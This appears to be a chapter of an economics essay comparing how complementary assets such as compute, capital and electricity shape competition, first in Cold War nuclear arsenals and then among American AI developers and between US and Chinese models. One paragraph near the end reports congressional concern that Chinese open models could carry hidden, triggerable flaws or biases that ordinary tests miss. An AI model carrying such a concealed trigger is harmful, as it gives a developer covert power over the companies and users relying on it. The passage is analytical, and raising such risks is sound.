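In 1955 the Soviet Union had 200 nuclear weapons, which should have been plenty if a few were enough, but it would have had difficulty getting them to the United States. Its main bomber of the early 1950s, a copy of the B-29, could reach most American cities only on a one-way trip, while American bombers could reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in 1957, but the early ones were huge, took hours to prepare and stood on open launch pads.

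A weapon also has to survive long enough for its owner to use it. If a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of a country's missiles, the country needs 100 to have about ten left. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory. The United States had several times as many, as well as missiles on submarines and more than a thousand long-range bombers. Nikita Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba partly to make up for this disadvantage.

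Submarines and underground silos solved the problem, but they took years to build. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had as many intercontinental missiles as the United States and had modern missile submarines at sea. In 1972 the two countries agreed to freeze their land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had built the bomb four years after the end of the war, but the complementary assets that made it a dependable threat, which were bombers, missiles and submarines, took most of the two decades.

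Scholars disagree about how much the American lead was worth in the meantime. In a 2013 study of nuclear crises, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. The same year, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 threats meant to make another state give something up, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. The two results partly concern different questions, since Kroenig studied only crises between nuclear-armed countries.

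The Cuban missile crisis can support either the view that a larger nuclear arsenal gives a country more leverage or the view that a smaller one is enough to deter a stronger rival. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had eight times as many warheads as Khrushchev and was still unwilling to risk losing a few cities. Before 1949, when the United States had the only atomic bombs, it could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

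### When a small quantity is enough

Technical parity brings rivals closest to strategic parity when a small quantity of the technology achieves most of the effect. Suppose one country can make 1,000 of something and its rival only 100. If each unit adds the same amount, as with trucks, the first country is ten times as strong. If the first 100 achieve nearly everything that 1,000 could, the two are almost equal. Jet fighters in 1945 were much closer to the first case, and nuclear weapons are much closer to the second. North Korea has perhaps 50 warheads, and other governments are very careful about attacking it even though its economy is about a sixtieth the size of South Korea's.

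Codebreaking is partly such a case. Britain had only ten Colossus machines by the end of the Second World War, and it used them to read messages between Hitler's headquarters and his generals. One decoded message could help a whole army, so a hundred machines would not have been ten times as useful. But the organization around the machines was large. The codebreaking center at Bletchley Park had nearly 9,000 staff by early 1945, and it depended on radio operators elsewhere to intercept the messages.

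Similarly, Google had to write its search engine only once to serve everyone. It needed more computers as it grew, but advertising paid for them.

How much technology is enough also depends on the goal. A few nuclear weapons can make an invasion too dangerous to attempt, but they are nearly useless for occupying a country or propping up its government. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, both to opponents without nuclear weapons.

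## AI companies with similar models and different assets

A company can train an AI model once and serve everyone with it, much as Google could with its search engine. But every answer uses compute, and in 2026 the leading AI developers were spending billions of dollars on compute each quarter. Google owns most of the data centers it uses. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly rent theirs. The three companies' models are about equally good, so comparing the companies is one way to learn how much assets other than the model matter.

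### Two forecasts from 2024

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), the business-school economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj based a forecast on Teece's theory. They expected the knowledge behind AI models to leak. In early 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to researchers who applied for it, and about a week later someone posted the parameters online. By the end of that year, 30 percent of the language models introduced by startups and universities were based on Llama or its direct descendants. The economists thought secrecy still gave the pioneers some protection, because people learn much of the craft of training a model by working with others who have done it. But employees change jobs, and the economists did not expect secrecy or patents to keep competitors out for long.

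They expected complementary assets to do that instead, and listed six. One is the compute for training. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $10 billion, by the end of 2024. Another is the ability to serve a finished model to users. By one informal estimate, running ChatGPT might cost more each week than it had cost to train its model. The others are safety and governance procedures, benchmarks for measuring models, training data that is not public, and data from users, whose corrections improve a model and so attract more users.

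The economists concluded that a few companies would control the leading models and that most newcomers would build applications on top of them, like the makers of smartphone apps. They saw some hope in a "rogue" giant, most likely Meta, that might give its models away to weaken its rivals. They also allowed for exceptions such as protein research, where much of the training data is public and universities could afford the compute, so an academic team soon followed DeepMind's AlphaFold with its own model.

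Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replied that they had probably picked the wrong assets. He agreed that many companies would be able to make good models, and he had written a book about how complementary assets protect incumbents. But in the 1990s he and many others had expected telephone companies to win the internet because they owned the lines to people's homes. By the time regulators had largely succeeded in opening those networks, nobody thought the telephone companies would win. The winner was Google, which had not existed when people began to worry about the telephone companies. Gans thinks it won by solving the internet's biggest problem, which was how to find things. He expects some company to win AI the same way, but he doesn't claim to know what AI's biggest problem is. His candidates included false answers, safety, and AIs talking to one another.

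The telephone example is weaker than it looks. If regulators did open the networks, that may be one reason the telephone companies didn't win, and nobody has opened Amazon's or Google's data centers in the same way. Gans's theory is also hard to test, because people can say that any winner solved the biggest problem.

Azoulay and his coauthors conceded that the decisive assets might not be visible yet. Even then, they expected a few companies to dominate, though perhaps ones that did not exist yet. Both sides therefore expected AI to have few winners, and disagreed mainly about whether those would be companies that were already rich.

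### How close the models are

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first with 169 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so Google was about two and a half months behind.

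The order kept changing. *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (Linford, 2026) reported that at the end of October a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, came first on an index from another testing firm, Artificial Analysis. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

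Models with similar overall scores can differ in ways that matter to customers. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch's index, it scored a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The research firm SemiAnalysis ranked the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields but called it bad at software engineering (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*).

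*Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) attributes part of Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, a programming tool. If Anthropic earns more than OpenAI, the reason may be a better product for the highest-paying customers rather than any difference in the companies' other assets.

### Revenue and valuation

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | $16.8 billion | $127.6 billion for its parent company, Alphabet, including $30.7 billion from Google Cloud |
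| Operating profit or loss | Loss of $13.5 billion | Profit of about 11% of revenue, after adjustments | Profit of $40.6 billion for Alphabet, including $11.1 billion from Google Cloud |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round it was trying to close | $1.5 trillion at its share offering | None separate from Alphabet's |
| Data centers | Rents most | Rents most | Owns most |

Alphabet's figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Search alone brought in half of the quarter's revenue, so the company's totals are a poor measure of what its AI models earn. Google Cloud, which rents out computers and sells AI services, is a better measure, though it also sells plenty of ordinary computing. Its revenue doubled in a year, and its profit for the quarter was larger than OpenAI's revenue, which The Next Web put at about $10 billion. Anthropic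 was one of its customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to compare, since both make most of their money selling access to their models and both rent their compute. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth in the third quarter partly to several Claude models that people disliked and to GPT-6 Astra's good reception.

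OpenAI then had the same trouble. Its revenue grew 50 percent between the second and third quarters but stalled when GPT-6.2 disappointed customers, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). At the end of November, OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had hoped.

If these accounts are right, customers react to a better or worse model within months, which is more like early web search than the browser market under Microsoft. The evidence is thin, since Anthropic still grew 45 percent in its bad quarter and people inside OpenAI may have found it convenient to blame the new model. It is also odd that a model near the top of Epoch's index would disappoint paying customers. Either the benchmarks don't measure something customers care about, or customers wanted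 a bigger improvement for their money.

Valuation measures what investors expect, and it can change much faster than revenue. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling about 5 percent of the company in a share offering. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). That added nearly $700 billion to Anthropic's valuation in about two weeks, though its business probably didn't change that much in that time.

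A high valuation is still useful because a company can sell shares to pay for compute. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles* that OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion, after cutting both the amount and the valuation from earlier plans. A few disappointing months with one model had made capital harder to get.

### Who controls Anthropic

Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in mid-2026, and estimates put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens. Both investments have been extremely profitable on paper. Amazon had invested about $8 billion by early 2026, and in April it valued its holding at $74 billion. But a share of Anthropic's profits does not by itself give either company a say in its decisions.

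Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, describes how voting power is divided. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. Anthropic's business partners are the main holders of a class of non-voting shares.

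Amazon and Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can influence the company in another way because its models run in their data centers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that would help them compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each sell compute to Anthropic, own part of the company, use its models and compete with it.

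The contracts also put most of the risk on Anthropic, which would suffer well before its suppliers if demand fell. It has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing and owes much of that money even if it doesn't need the compute, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. With chip leases, the total may reach $750 billion or more. As of June, Anthropic's own customers had promised it only about $10.8 billion in future payments, and many can leave with little or no notice.

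Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its computing suppliers. It spent years developing software that lets it move work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In the fall of 2026 it also began arranging data centers for its own use, at a cost of $125.2 billion over five years. It will still be a tenant, because other companies will find the land and power and manage the buildings. Contracts also don't guarantee working machines. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* pointed out that a supplier still has to get permits and electricity before the capacity exists.

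Anthropic has made money so far despite renting its compute. In the second quarter it spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion. Its position is roughly that of the inventor who did best in the bargaining example, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have all sold it compute and good copies of its models are slow to appear. In October, the best open-weight model was still six to seven months behind the leading closed ones, at least on Epoch's cybersecurity tests.

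Owning data centers is also risky, because Google would be left with them if demand for AI collapsed. Alphabet spent a record $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter, and $9.1 billion more cash went out than came in, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Google could probably afford a collapse better than Anthropic could, because it has income from search advertising.

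### Whether compute is a generic asset

Azoulay and his coauthors list compute first among the assets that big companies might control. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, May 2026) calls it a generic asset that gives nobody much of an advantage, because "anyone can rent compute." Both views can be right because they concern different buyers.

Hydari and Muzaffar write about companies that sell AI products for work such as accounting and law, usually built on someone else's model. Such a company needs a modest amount of compute and can rent it at a posted price. Anthropic's compute bill in the second quarter was about $60 million a day. To get compute on that scale, it has to sign contracts years in advance with a handful of suppliers, most of which also make competing models. Whether an asset is generic can depend on the country, as it did for Soviet computer makers, and for compute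 it also depends on the quantity needed.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. In Teece's sense, most compute is generic even for a frontier developer. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, agreed in 2026 to provide Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion worth of compute on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The same chips can run either company's models. But Nvidia's chips are not perfectly interchangeable with Google's or Amazon's, since Anthropic needed years of software work to switch among them.

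But a generic asset can still be scarce. Its owner can then charge a high price or serve itself first, though a developer with enough money can usually find another supplier. This seems to describe compute for frontier models in 2026 fairly well. Compute is a serious obstacle for a startup and a large expense for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand.

Hydari and Muzaffar think the assets that matter for smaller AI companies are those that make somebody accountable. An AI system can draft an audit, but a client may also need a licensed accountant to sign it, records that would satisfy a court, and a procedure that regulators accept. These assets are cospecialized with the AI product, since each makes the other more useful. They warn that companies often give up such assets by accident. If a legal software firm lets customers reach it only through another company's AI agent, that company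 may copy the software's functions or send customers elsewhere.

This complicates the 2024 forecast's comparison with smartphone apps. A company that builds on someone else's model is not necessarily in a weak position if it owns something the model's developer can't easily get.

### Companies with customers and capital but weaker models

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earned the five highest scores that Mantell and Stewart reported in October. Apple, Microsoft and Meta had as much money as any company and billions of customers, but none of them had a model with a top-five score.

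Apple bought access to the frontier model it lacked. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would be the basis for the next version of Apple's own models, including those behind its assistant, Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple an estimated $20 billion for default placement in 2022, so access to Apple's customers cost about 20 times as much as access to a frontier model.

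The two deals differ in that each search brings Google advertising money, while a better Siri earns Apple nothing directly. But the low price for the model also makes sense because several developers have good ones. Apple could have gone to OpenAI or Anthropic instead, while Google had no other way to become the default on an iPhone.

Microsoft has invested in two competing AI developers. In October 2025, a restructuring of OpenAI left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company and the right to use its technology until 2032. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A few weeks later, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, so it stands to gain whichever of the two does better. Microsoft's profit in the quarter to September 2026 was $36.6 billion, although much of that came from older products such as Office.

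Meta tried hardest to build a leading model itself. It had the chips, and its apps reach more than three billion people a day. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work. Meta then had most of the six assets in the 2024 forecast, but its spending on chips and researchers still did not produce a model that caught up with the leaders.

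Meta also stopped being the rogue giant that Azoulay and his coauthors had hoped for. Mark Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, and the following April it introduced a new model, Muse Spark, without releasing the parameters. Gans had never believed that an incumbent would keep giving its models away. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity tests came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

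### More developers in a concentrated market

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted nine developers of language models for work such as reasoning and coding in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of models rose from 22 to 453. It also found that two developers had a model offering the best quality for a given price three years ago, and that eight do now, including some specialized newcomers. A model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

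Buyers have benefited, as Teece's theory predicts when copying is easy. The quality-adjusted price of using a language model fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Total bills may still rise, because AI agents use far more compute per task than chatbots do.

The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic." A count of developers says little about concentration, because most of the new ones may be tiny. Economists often use a measure that gives more weight to large companies:

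effective number of companies = 1 / (the sum of each company's market share squared)

Suppose three developers have 30 percent of the market each. If six others share the remaining 10 percent, the effective number is 3.68. If 44 others share it, the effective number is 3.70. The market has gone from nine developers to 47 and is almost exactly as concentrated as before. (These shares are made up, since the OECD found that good data on market shares is hard to get.)

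The markets for compute are concentrated too. In 2023 three companies had 74 percent of the world's cloud business, and Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the type of chip most AI developers use. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. Few of the 47 developers can spend close to that much.

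### How the forecasts have held up

Azoulay and his coauthors were right that secrecy would not keep competitors out, but they may have underrated the value of a short lead. A developer that stays six months ahead can meanwhile charge for its best model and have a new one ready when competitors copy it. So far, they have also been right that a few companies would dominate. They were too pessimistic about newcomers, several of which now make competitive models instead of only building applications on them.

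The companies' six assets have mattered to very different degrees. Compute for training and for serving users has been essential. Anthropic's reputation for safety helped it win business customers, according to Nolan. Control of benchmarks has not mattered much, because outside groups such as Epoch and Artificial Analysis run many of the influential ones, and Artificial Analysis now hides 60 percent of its tests. User data has not obviously been decisive. The Gemini app has a billion users, yet Google was behind two companies that started with far fewer. Private training data is hard to judge because developers rarely disclose what they use.

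Gans could cite Anthropic, which began as a startup and now has more revenue from AI models than OpenAI. The problem it has most plausibly solved is getting AI to do a programmer's work instead of just giving advice about it. But Anthropic was already a leading developer when Gans wrote, so it is not much like the unknown company he had in mind, and two years is too short to name a winner.

His comparison with the telephone companies also fails in one important respect. The telephone companies got little from Google's success beyond monthly internet fees. Google and Amazon own large parts of Anthropic and rent it much of its compute, so they will make a great deal of money if Anthropic wins, though they won't have the votes to control it.

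## Chinese and American AI developers

American AI developers can get nearly as much compute as they can pay for. Their Chinese competitors often can't, because the US government limits which chips they may buy and, since November 2026, how many they may rent abroad. Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so comparing the two countries helps show how much a scarce asset matters.

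### How far behind Chinese models are

A Chinese model is six months behind if the best American model was about equally good six months earlier. But developers release models only every few months, and an American model rarely has exactly the same score. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to deal with this. Comparing a Chinese model with the American one that scored just above it makes the gap look too small, and using the one just below makes it look too large. The third way is to draw a line through the scores.

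DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed American investors in January 2025, scored about 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini had scored 136.6 four months earlier, in September, and its o1 had scored 142.7 one month earlier, in December. A straight line between those two scores reaches R1's in late October, which puts R1 about three months behind American models.

The gap then grows until the next good Chinese release. By the same method, Alibaba's Qwen3 was about four months behind in July 2025. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's table had clearly beaten Qwen3 by December, so the gap had doubled. Epoch puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14.

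Government testers get similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing center, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to CFR, an American think tank. The UK's AI Security Institute tests only cybersecurity skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

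| Date | Chinese model | Source of estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Calculated from Epoch's scores | 3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 | Calculated from Epoch's scores | 4 |
| December 2025 | Qwen3 | Calculated from Epoch's scores | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3–6 |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, cybersecurity only | 4–7 |
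| October 2026 | Best open-weight model, from Z.ai | Epoch, cybersecurity only | 6–7 |

These figures show no clear trend, although people have announced one several times. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a chatbot ranking and cost 40 percent less, which led to a story titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026). But Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 as its best model a month earlier.

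By December the lead looked large again. On the latest index from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came 12th. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth under the old tests, and part of the drop was due to a harder set introduced in October. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), thinks the new tests reveal a real weakness, because they include more long software and science tasks. Qi also suspects that American developers are pulling ahead by using their models to build better ones.

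Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. It was 2.7 percent in Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026), and 6 percent in June by Bloomberg Intelligence's measure, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. A few percent sounds trivial, but these scales have no natural zero. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points since January 2026. That is about 5 percent of a score of 160, and it took closed models four months to make that much progress. (At their long-run rate of 14 points a year, it would have taken them seven.)

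The best Chinese models were probably about half a year behind in late 2026, and perhaps further behind on long, difficult tasks.

### Learning from American models

Chinese developers have closed part of the gap by distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million Claude exchanges, which it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. American developers have since become better at blocking distillation. In Teece's terms, they are trying to make their models harder to copy.

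This seems to be working to some extent. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The safeguards helped delay it, and new American limits on compute could push it into 2027, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). DeepSeek researchers estimated that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

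tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers can do with domestic compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies slowed down. If much of the Chinese progress comes from American models, it would slow down too. DeepSeek's estimate suggests that distillation is worth three to six months, which is a lot compared with the present gap but wouldn't leave China years behind.

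### Heim's argument about compute

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (Heim), he argued that this would reveal little about the two countries' relative strength, because the United States owned far more AI chips, and better ones. He thought this advantage would strongly influence which country's economy AI transformed and whose technology the rest of the world used.

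His prediction was too optimistic about China's models, which were about eight months behind American models at the end of 2025. This doesn't weaken the rest of his argument, because if anything he conceded more to China than he needed to.

The best public estimates of each country's compute are incomplete and somewhat old. In Epoch's May 2025 data on large clusters of AI chips, clusters in the United States had about 75 percent of the total performance and those in China had 15 percent. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, and Chinese companies had reasons not to disclose theirs. They could also rent chips in other countries, so counting only the chips in China understates what they could use.

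The difference in new production is larger. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In December Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated that Huawei's 2025 output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, falling to 4 percent in 2026 because Nvidia was growing faster. Both men supported export controls, but their estimates are consistent with how Chinese developers have behaved.

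Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026), Moonshot was reportedly looking in early November 2026 for Nvidia chips in Europe that it could use remotely, which American law still allowed. An American rule that took effect on November 19 requires a license before a Chinese company can use a large cluster of advanced American chips in a foreign data center. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, a tiny fraction of the number that Meta had planned to own two years earlier.

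Moonshot canceled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to The Business Times, the company expects that losing all access to foreign compute would increase the time between its major models from six months to a year or more. Asian data centers have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

### Why compute matters after training

Compute also limits how much work a trained model can do. Roughly,

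number of agents running at once = compute available for inference / compute that each agent uses

If two countries have equally good models but one has five times the compute, it can run five times as many agents. (How much the extra agents are worth is a separate question.)

Customers and researchers also compete for the same chips. Suppose two developers each need 20 units of compute to serve their customers, and one has 100 units while the other has 25. The first has 80 left for developing its next model and the second has 5, so a 4 to 1 lead in total compute becomes a 16 to 1 lead in research. The smaller developer can turn customers away to free compute for research, but then it earns less and learns less about what customers want.

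Something similar was happening at Alibaba. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of its Qwen models, said that meeting existing demand used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount of compute into research for its next generation of models. He thought there was less than a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years.

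The most common reply to Heim is that efficiency can make up for having fewer chips. A model that needs a quarter as much compute for each task can do as much with a quarter of the chips, and Chinese developers have been very good at making models more efficient. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, credits the openness of Chinese AI with letting it stay close to the frontier despite having much less compute. Z.ai reports that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, perform as well as models about three or four times its size. But an efficient technique gives China a lasting advantage only if others can't copy it, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods, which lets American developers use them on more and better chips.

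### Electricity, factories and robots

Electricity is one of China's complementary assets in AI. China generates more than twice as much of it as the United States. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, while the United States added about 50. Much of the Chinese capacity was solar and wind, which don't run all the time. American developers with plenty of chips may have to wait for the electricity to run them.

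Cheap, plentiful electricity can partly make up for weaker chips. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system that links 384 of its chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could do almost twice as much computation as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used about four times as much electricity. A country with electricity to spare can accept that, but it still needs to make more than five times as many chips for each system, and China is short of chips.

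China has a clearer advantage if AI's main economic effect comes through machines. It has close to 30 percent of the world's manufacturing, and in 2024 its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than the rest of the world combined and almost nine times as many as American factories. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) puts the United States ahead in software and China in AI that works in the physical world. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for improving manufacturing, health care and other sectors. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes a Chinese program that covers everything from chips to applications.

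Most of these robots are ordinary factory machines that don't depend on a frontier model. They could give China experience, suppliers and customers for more capable robots, as card machines did for IBM in computers. But the AI needed for those robots may not be ready. Caixin reports that robots succeeded at about 12 percent of real-world tasks in a test cited by the Stanford index. Until that improves, a country with many robots is getting value from a quite different technology than a country with many software agents, and software agents have earned much more so far.

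### Chinese models in American companies

EMI needed salespeople and repair staff in the United States to sell its scanner, and Netscape needed computer makers to install its browser. A developer of open-weight models needs neither, because engineers anywhere can download the model and adapt it themselves. Alibaba's Qwen is the model they adapt most often, with more than 100,000 modified versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of March 2026.

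Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, investigated how American companies use such models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), examines the food delivery company DoorDash, the rental platform Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses versions of Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarize about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses.

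The chairmen concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that American developers offer no open model that competes on price and performance. The models became this capable fairly recently. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

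Open weights also get around China's shortage of chips. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, so Alibaba doesn't have to supply any compute. In principle, any data center in the world can run Chinese models.

The disadvantage is that Alibaba doesn't necessarily get paid. Airbnb and DoorDash both told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI (2026), while Anthropic took in about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Z.ai's revenue has been doubling every year, so its total for 2026 may exceed what Anthropic takes in per day. Most of the benefit goes to customers for now, but investors valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July, so they must expect it to find a way to charge.

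Garbarino and Moolenaar are more worried about power than money. They compare the Chinese models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. State funds and subsidized compute help Chinese developers operate at a loss, and the chairmen expect the developers to raise prices once customers depend on them. New licenses already require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

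The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A phone network needs parts and repairs from its supplier, but a model on Airbnb's servers would keep working if Alibaba stopped supporting it. If Alibaba withheld the next version, Airbnb could switch to one of many other models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Such a delay would be a nuisance, but it gives a foreign government much less leverage than Windows gave Microsoft over Compaq.

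Hidden behavior is a more serious concern. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may have security flaws or biases that ordinary tests don't detect. A developer that could trigger such a flaw at will would have power over the companies using its model. The chairmen's public findings describe this as a risk, and the report also has a classified annex.

Open models may give China influence in subtler ways. If engineers in many countries learn to build on Qwen, they may find it easier to use Chinese cloud services and chips later. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that the United States should support its own open models, partly to counter this. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. But engineers can usually replace one language model with another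 more easily than they could move a program off Windows, so a popular open model locks in its users less than Windows does.

### Whether China can spread AI through its economy

Jeffrey Ding believes that China is much weaker at diffusing technology than at inventing it. He divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, an annual comparison of countries, into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th for innovation and about 47th for diffusion.

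Ding made a similar comparison for AI training by counting universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, a rough measure of where a country can train competent AI engineers. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He also found that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial software and robots. China's success with consumer technology such as mobile payments had made the rest of its economy look more advanced than it was.

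In his 2024 book, Ding still expected the United States to be better than China at spreading AI. He also expects technologies like AI to take decades to raise productivity across an economy, so one good year for Chinese models is weak evidence against his view.

Ding's rankings rely mostly on data from around 2020, and some of the evidence has since changed. By 2023 China had 470 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, more than Germany and well above the 295 in the United States. In June 2025, according to official Chinese statistics, 515 million people used generative AI, twice as many as six months earlier. Many may only have been chatting with it, which is the kind of consumer success Ding warned against overrating. The robot figures are harder to dismiss because factories bought the robots for production.

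His measures also have problems. Many of the index's indicators adjust for population or the size of the economy. That is reasonable for judging how efficient a country is, but a country of 1.4 billion people can rank 47th and still have more firms using a technology than almost any other country. The university count depends on publications at elite conferences, but an engineer who adapts an existing model for a factory may not need a professor who publishes there.

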